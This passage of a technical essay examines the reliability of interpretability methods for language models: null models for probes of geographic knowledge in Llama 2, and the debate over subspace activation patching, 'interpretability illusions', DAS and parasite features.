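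To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place in that country, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. For the largest Llama 2 model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, compared with 0.5 for random predictions. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space itself, since markers for larger regions could have the same effect. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every representation he tested did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. He concludes that successful decoding can't establish that language models have world models, but he doesn't claim that they lack them.

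### A share reproduced is not a share caused

The heater in the first section's example could account for 0.3 of a degree because it physically added 0.3 of a degree to the reading. Nobody has shown that probe scores add up in this way. So if a random network gets an R² of 0.38 and the trained one gets, say, 0.50, we can't divide one score by the other and conclude that 76% of the finding is an artifact and 24% is real.

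Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo are a counterexample. They compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received ELMo's learned word embeddings. Linear probes identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on the trained layer and 96.3% on the untrained network. But on the random tags, accuracy was about 65% on the trained layer and 76% on the untrained network. Word identity is evidently harder to read from the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe there relies on something else, which training has produced. If so, the two part-of-speech scores are nearly equal but have largely different causes.

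The same could be true of geography. The embeddings may be enough to place a name in the right country, and the trained layers may also compute the country from facts stored in their weights. This would be overdetermination, and we couldn't determine from a random network's score which source the trained network's later layers use.

Barenholtz ran an experiment that is closer to elimination, because it uses the original network. He estimated the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that static word vectors can predict, removed it, and trained new probes on the rest. R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the word vectors. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference. The probe's success therefore depends heavily on information that word vectors also contain.

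However, this removes the shared information even if Llama's layers computed it. Most of that information concerns which country a place is in, and removing everything that a linear code for the country could predict brought R² down to 0.01 or less. To find out where the information comes from, one could remove the country from the embeddings, run the model, and check whether the later layers restore it.

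The share also depends on how one measures it. The entity vectors reach nearly nine tenths of Llama's R², but their median prediction error is 2,450 kilometres, compared with 760 kilometres for Llama.

"Artifact" is a questionable word for the geographic information in Pythia's embeddings, because the embeddings are learned weights and acquired that information from training on text. Finding it there is evidence that the deeper layers didn't build the whole map, but it isn't evidence against the model having learned where places are.

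### Choosing the null model

A probe result can pass against one null model and fail against another without contradiction, because each null model preserves different properties. Méloux and colleagues make the same point in the revised version of their paper and ask researchers to report which null model they chose.

| Comparison | What it leaves in place | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
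| Guessing | How common each label is | The activations carry some information about the label |
| All weights random | The network's design and consistent inputs | Training made more of the information readable |
| Only the blocks random | The learned embeddings as well | Trained blocks preserve or add more than random ones |
| Static word vectors | Fixed associations between words | The network offers more than these associations |
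| A random tag for each word | The network and the identity of words | The probe is not relying on memorised words alone |

A null model that changes too much is easy to beat. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of geography in smaller models, shuffled the target values and retrained the probes ten times. Shuffling the coordinates breaks every link between a name and its location, so GloVe vectors would pass this test as easily as Llama.

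A null model can also change too little. Méloux and colleagues list several options that need little compute, including a random rotation of the activations at the layer under study. This rotation would not change the results of the kind of linear probe that Gurnee and Tegmark used, because the probe's weights can rotate with the activations and make the same predictions. All 100 null results would equal the real one, and p would be 101/101, or 1, however much geography the model had learned. A rotation might still be a useful control for a claim about single neurons, because it changes their individual activations.

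*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into other runs and trained probes to predict which states would lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state was. The paper therefore used two controls. One gave all the states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position unchanged.

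On the layers in the main results, all 50 probes beat the second control. The average lead was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position can't explain the lead, because the control had the same information about position. Some other difference between the states still could, and ruling it out would require a control that also preserves that difference.

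## Subspace patching: when the test for an illusion also rejects a sound result

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To learn what the network does use, researchers change its internal activity and see what happens to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that one popular experiment of this kind can succeed because of an artifact, a pathway through the network that the experiment itself opens. They proposed a test for such cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that the test also rejects sound results.

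### Patching a component and patching a direction

In activation patching, researchers copy part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store one component's activations from that run, then substitute them for the component's own when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

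A component's activations may hold many kinds of information, and subspace patching replaces only some of it. In the simplest case, researchers choose a direction v of length 1. If a is the list of activations from the first run and b the list from the second, the patched list is

b + (a·v − b·v)v.

The dot products a·v and b·v measure how strongly v is present in each run. The patch replaces the second run's value along v with the first run's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged.

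Geiger and colleagues (2023) developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. DAS adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output in the intended way. Because DAS selects directions by their effect, it may find one that changes the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

### How a direction can work without carrying the signal

A patch along a direction v can change the output only if the activation along v differs between the two runs and affects later parts of the network. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is *causally disconnected*, which means the activation along it differs between the runs but has no effect on later parts of the network. The other is *dormant*, which means the activation along it hardly differs between the runs but would change the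 output if it were changed. When researchers patch along the sum of the two, the difference along the disconnected direction causes the patch to change the activation along the dormant one, which changes the output.

Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x and has three hidden units with values [x, 0, x]. The output weights are [0, 2, 1], so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal.

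Suppose the network is running on x = 1 and someone patches in activity from a run with x = 5. Patching the third unit gives hidden values of [1, 0, 5] and an output of 5. Another patch uses the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit. The component along this direction is 1/√2 when x = 1 and 5/√2 when x = 5, so the patch adds (4/√2)·(1, 1, 0)/√2, or 2 to each of the first two units. The hidden values become [3, 2, 1] and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Both patches give the same output, although the second leaves the third unit at 1.

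### Names and facts in GPT-2

Their first real case was GPT-2 Small completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues (2023) had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which move information between tokens, produce a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. They add this signal to the residual stream, a running total that every component adds to and later components read from. Heads in later layers read the signal and copy the other name. Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block that processes each token separately, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little to the task.

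Makelov and colleagues patched activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, trying to make the model choose the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template left out of the training data.

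They measured a patch's success in two ways. The first is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. It averaged about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable. FLDD is 0% if the difference stays the same and 100% if the two names become equally probable. The second measure is interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

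The test for an illusion uses the weights that turn the MLP's 3,072 hidden values into its 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity cannot affect those outputs. These dimensions form the null space, and the dimensions at right angles to them form the row space. The test removes the null-space part of a direction and patches along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the direction relied on the disconnected part that was removed.

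| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Row-space part of the residual-stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual stream has no null space shared by all later components, so for the last row they used the null space of the three main heads that read the signal. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect. The heads whose contribution along it depended on the order of the names were the same ones Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the signal. The MLP direction lost most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

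They then repeated the search with random MLP weights, a null model like those used with probes. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP had learned.

The second case was factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a direction in an MLP that would make the model answer one prompt with the other's answer. Patching along these directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers used only the row-space part of each direction or patched the whole MLP.

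They connected this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, changing the activations along a single direction closely matched each ROME edit. Without its null-space part, that change had almost no effect, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. This could explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) found that ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to edit the fact, but it would be a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the edited layer had stored it.

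### A sound direction under the same test

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. The row space is the line through [0, 2, 1], and the component of [0, 0, 1] along this line is [0, 0.4, 0.2]. Patching with that component gives hidden values [1, 0.32, 1.16] and an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The sound direction loses 80% of its effect, so it counts as an illusion under the test.

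This calculation leaves the row-space part at a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales the part to length 1. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, rather than enlarging it as they say, and the patch then gives [1, 1.6, 1.8] and an output of 5. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test.

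| Direction patched from x = 1 to x = 5 | Full direction | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), carries the signal | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, illusory | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions fail the test without rescaling, the sound one by more, and both pass with rescaling. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two in this network, but the version that Makelov and colleagues used fails to detect the illusion rather than wrongly rejecting the sound direction.

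Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in this example. Rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes (1, 1, 0)/√2 the unit that carries the signal, while one of the other two units is disconnected and the other is dormant. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways, with no reason to call either copy the real one.

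GPT-2 differs because its signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. We can reproduce this in the small network by treating only the first two units as the MLP, with values [x, 0] and output weights [0, 2]. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 still gives an output of 5. But the row-space part is now [0, 1] in both runs, so patching along it leaves the output at 1, as does patching both units. The test now detects the illusion, but this depends on treating the MLP as a separate component. Makelov and colleagues defend that choice on the ground that researchers have found that MLPs and attention heads do different jobs.

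Rescaling still doesn't rule out false alarms. An MLP could have two units that both equal x, with output weights of 1 and −0.9. Changing the first unit from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4, but patching along its rescaled row-space part raises it by only 0.4, because that patch also changes the opposing unit. The test would therefore reject a unit that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer 8 MLP might contain two opposing subspaces of this kind. They think strong signals that almost exactly cancel are unlikely to be common, and their result with random weights supports them, but this argument rests on plausibility rather than on the test itself.

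### Is a 4% success rate a finding?

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction would have misled anyone. It had an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, on a task that GPT-2 gets right about 92% of the time. In their own study of Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, accuracy was around 85%. They regard 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, so a researcher who goes by accuracy would not have reported the direction.

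They object to FLDD because it can be large when behaviour doesn't change. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%. But that model already gave the two names almost equal probability. In the experiment on names, removing 46.7% of a typical logit difference lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the prediction stays the same.

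Makelov and colleagues defend FLDD by arguing that networks spread a signal over several components. Four heads write the position signal and three are its main readers, so changing one component may not flip the answer, but changing three with effects of this size would. Wu and colleagues' results support this. When they trained DAS on single heads in layer 8, accuracy was 0% for every head, including heads 6 and 10, whose removal from the full set did the most damage. Accuracy alone would make the heads that produce the signal look as irrelevant as the MLP.

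Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. A direction fitted this way might not work for any other fact, and may only return the other prompt's answer. These patches are therefore poor evidence about DAS as its developers use it, with many training examples and separate test examples. The objection matters less for the explanation of ROME, because ROME also fits each edit to one fact.

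### When perfect accuracy is not enough

High accuracy is limited evidence too. DAS looks for a match between a network and a proposed algorithm. It uses an *alignment map* to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and it restricts this map to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments on the task with names, their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random weights. Their maps could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

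Wu and colleagues had written that an algorithm with 100% accuracy is a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed. With unrestricted maps, an algorithm can reach that accuracy even though the network has learned nothing. But the proof doesn't apply to linear maps, so it doesn't directly affect results from ordinary DAS, such as those for Alpaca. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adds that nobody has yet found a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, which is some reason to keep the maps linear.

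Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps are not safe either. Using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates, they made the gender of a subject control whether Pythia-1B preferred a singular or a plural verb, so that "the man" led to "is" and "the woman" to "are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't normally follow one. The map had linked a direction that separates men from women to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. They call the result a parasite feature and regard Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case in which the first direction has no effect on the output. They prove that rotations alone can also produce parasite features under stricter assumptions, although rotations were less effective in their experiments.

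Their second example is a feature that researchers had already proposed: when adding two-digit numbers, a model might record whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this record in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the map had used. Accuracy on additions was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. With evenly distributed digits, 45% of such sums need a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made far more mistakes. They note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the result is strong evidence but not proof. They add that the model may represent the carry in some other way.

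### What follows for earlier findings

As evidence about earlier DAS results, Makelov and colleagues' illusions are a creation experiment, so they don't show whether DAS found a misleading direction in Alpaca or anywhere else. Makelov and colleagues don't claim that it did, and they present their residual-stream direction as a success for DAS.

Their argument about how common the illusion is matters more for earlier work. They expect it in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's output weights let some hidden direction write whatever signal the later component reads, and information about the feature usually survives in the null space. If they are right, DAS would probably find a working direction in such an MLP whether or not the MLP took part in the task. A large FLDD there would then be weak evidence that the MLP took part, and any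 earlier claim that relied on one would need further support.

Illusions are less of a concern for findings in the residual stream, because every update to a token's activity goes through it and an earlier component can't send the signal around the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* cites the advice to patch there to defend its own results. That 2025 study also chooses subspaces for their statistical independence rather than their patching effect, which removes the incentive to join a disconnected direction to a dormant one. Both precautions should make illusions rarer, but neither measures how many remain.

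To find out whether a particular earlier result was an illusion, researchers have to test the original network and direction. They can patch the whole component, trace which components write to the direction, and remove the direction to see whether the model still does the task.

### The value of a detector that raises false alarms

A test that sometimes rejects sound directions can still be useful. Suppose it flags 90% of illusory directions and 30% of sound ones. If half of all candidates are illusory, a flagged direction has a 75% chance of being illusory. If only 10% are illusory, that chance falls to 25%, but a direction that passes has less than a 2% chance of being illusory. In that case, the test is much better at ruling out an illusion than at confirming one.

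These rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Makelov and colleagues tried the row-space test on two directions that they had other reasons to trust, and both passed. For the second, which they calculated from how the later heads respond, the FLDD fell only from 111.5% to 106.5%. But the two directions hardly count as separate cases, because they represent the same signal in the same model and have a cosine similarity of 0.78.

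Another possible test is to reject any direction that has a larger effect than the whole component containing it. The MLP direction would fail, with an FLDD of 46.7% against −8% for the whole MLP. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction also exceeds its whole component, at 140.7% against 123.6%. Applied strictly, the test would therefore reject the residual-stream direction too, although it is the best-supported direction in the study.

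Researchers can also check whether a patch pushes a network into states it doesn't normally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless departures of this kind from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates this distinction. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from normal activity (distance relative to the normal spread in each direction) is above 2. It then labels the departure pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of a reference effect. Sound patches are supposed to have large effects, so the second criterion can't distinguish them from spurious ones.

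The first criterion may be far too strict. If activations in 768 dimensions are normally distributed, a typical activation has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28, so unless the software rescales the distance, it will flag unpatched activations. Checks of this kind can also miss illusions. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a patch along one direction is never longer than the difference between the two runs, so it can activate a dormant pathway while the activations stay within their natural scale.

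Sutter, Yao and colleagues also tried their diagnostic on a case where they expected no problem. They varied the model's activity along the two dimensions their map used and plotted how the output changed. For the gender rule and the carry, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which Pythia-1B handles well, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its own output. That is the right result, but it is only one sound case, and a diagnostic that wrongly flagged 30% of sound features would still pass this check 70% of the time.
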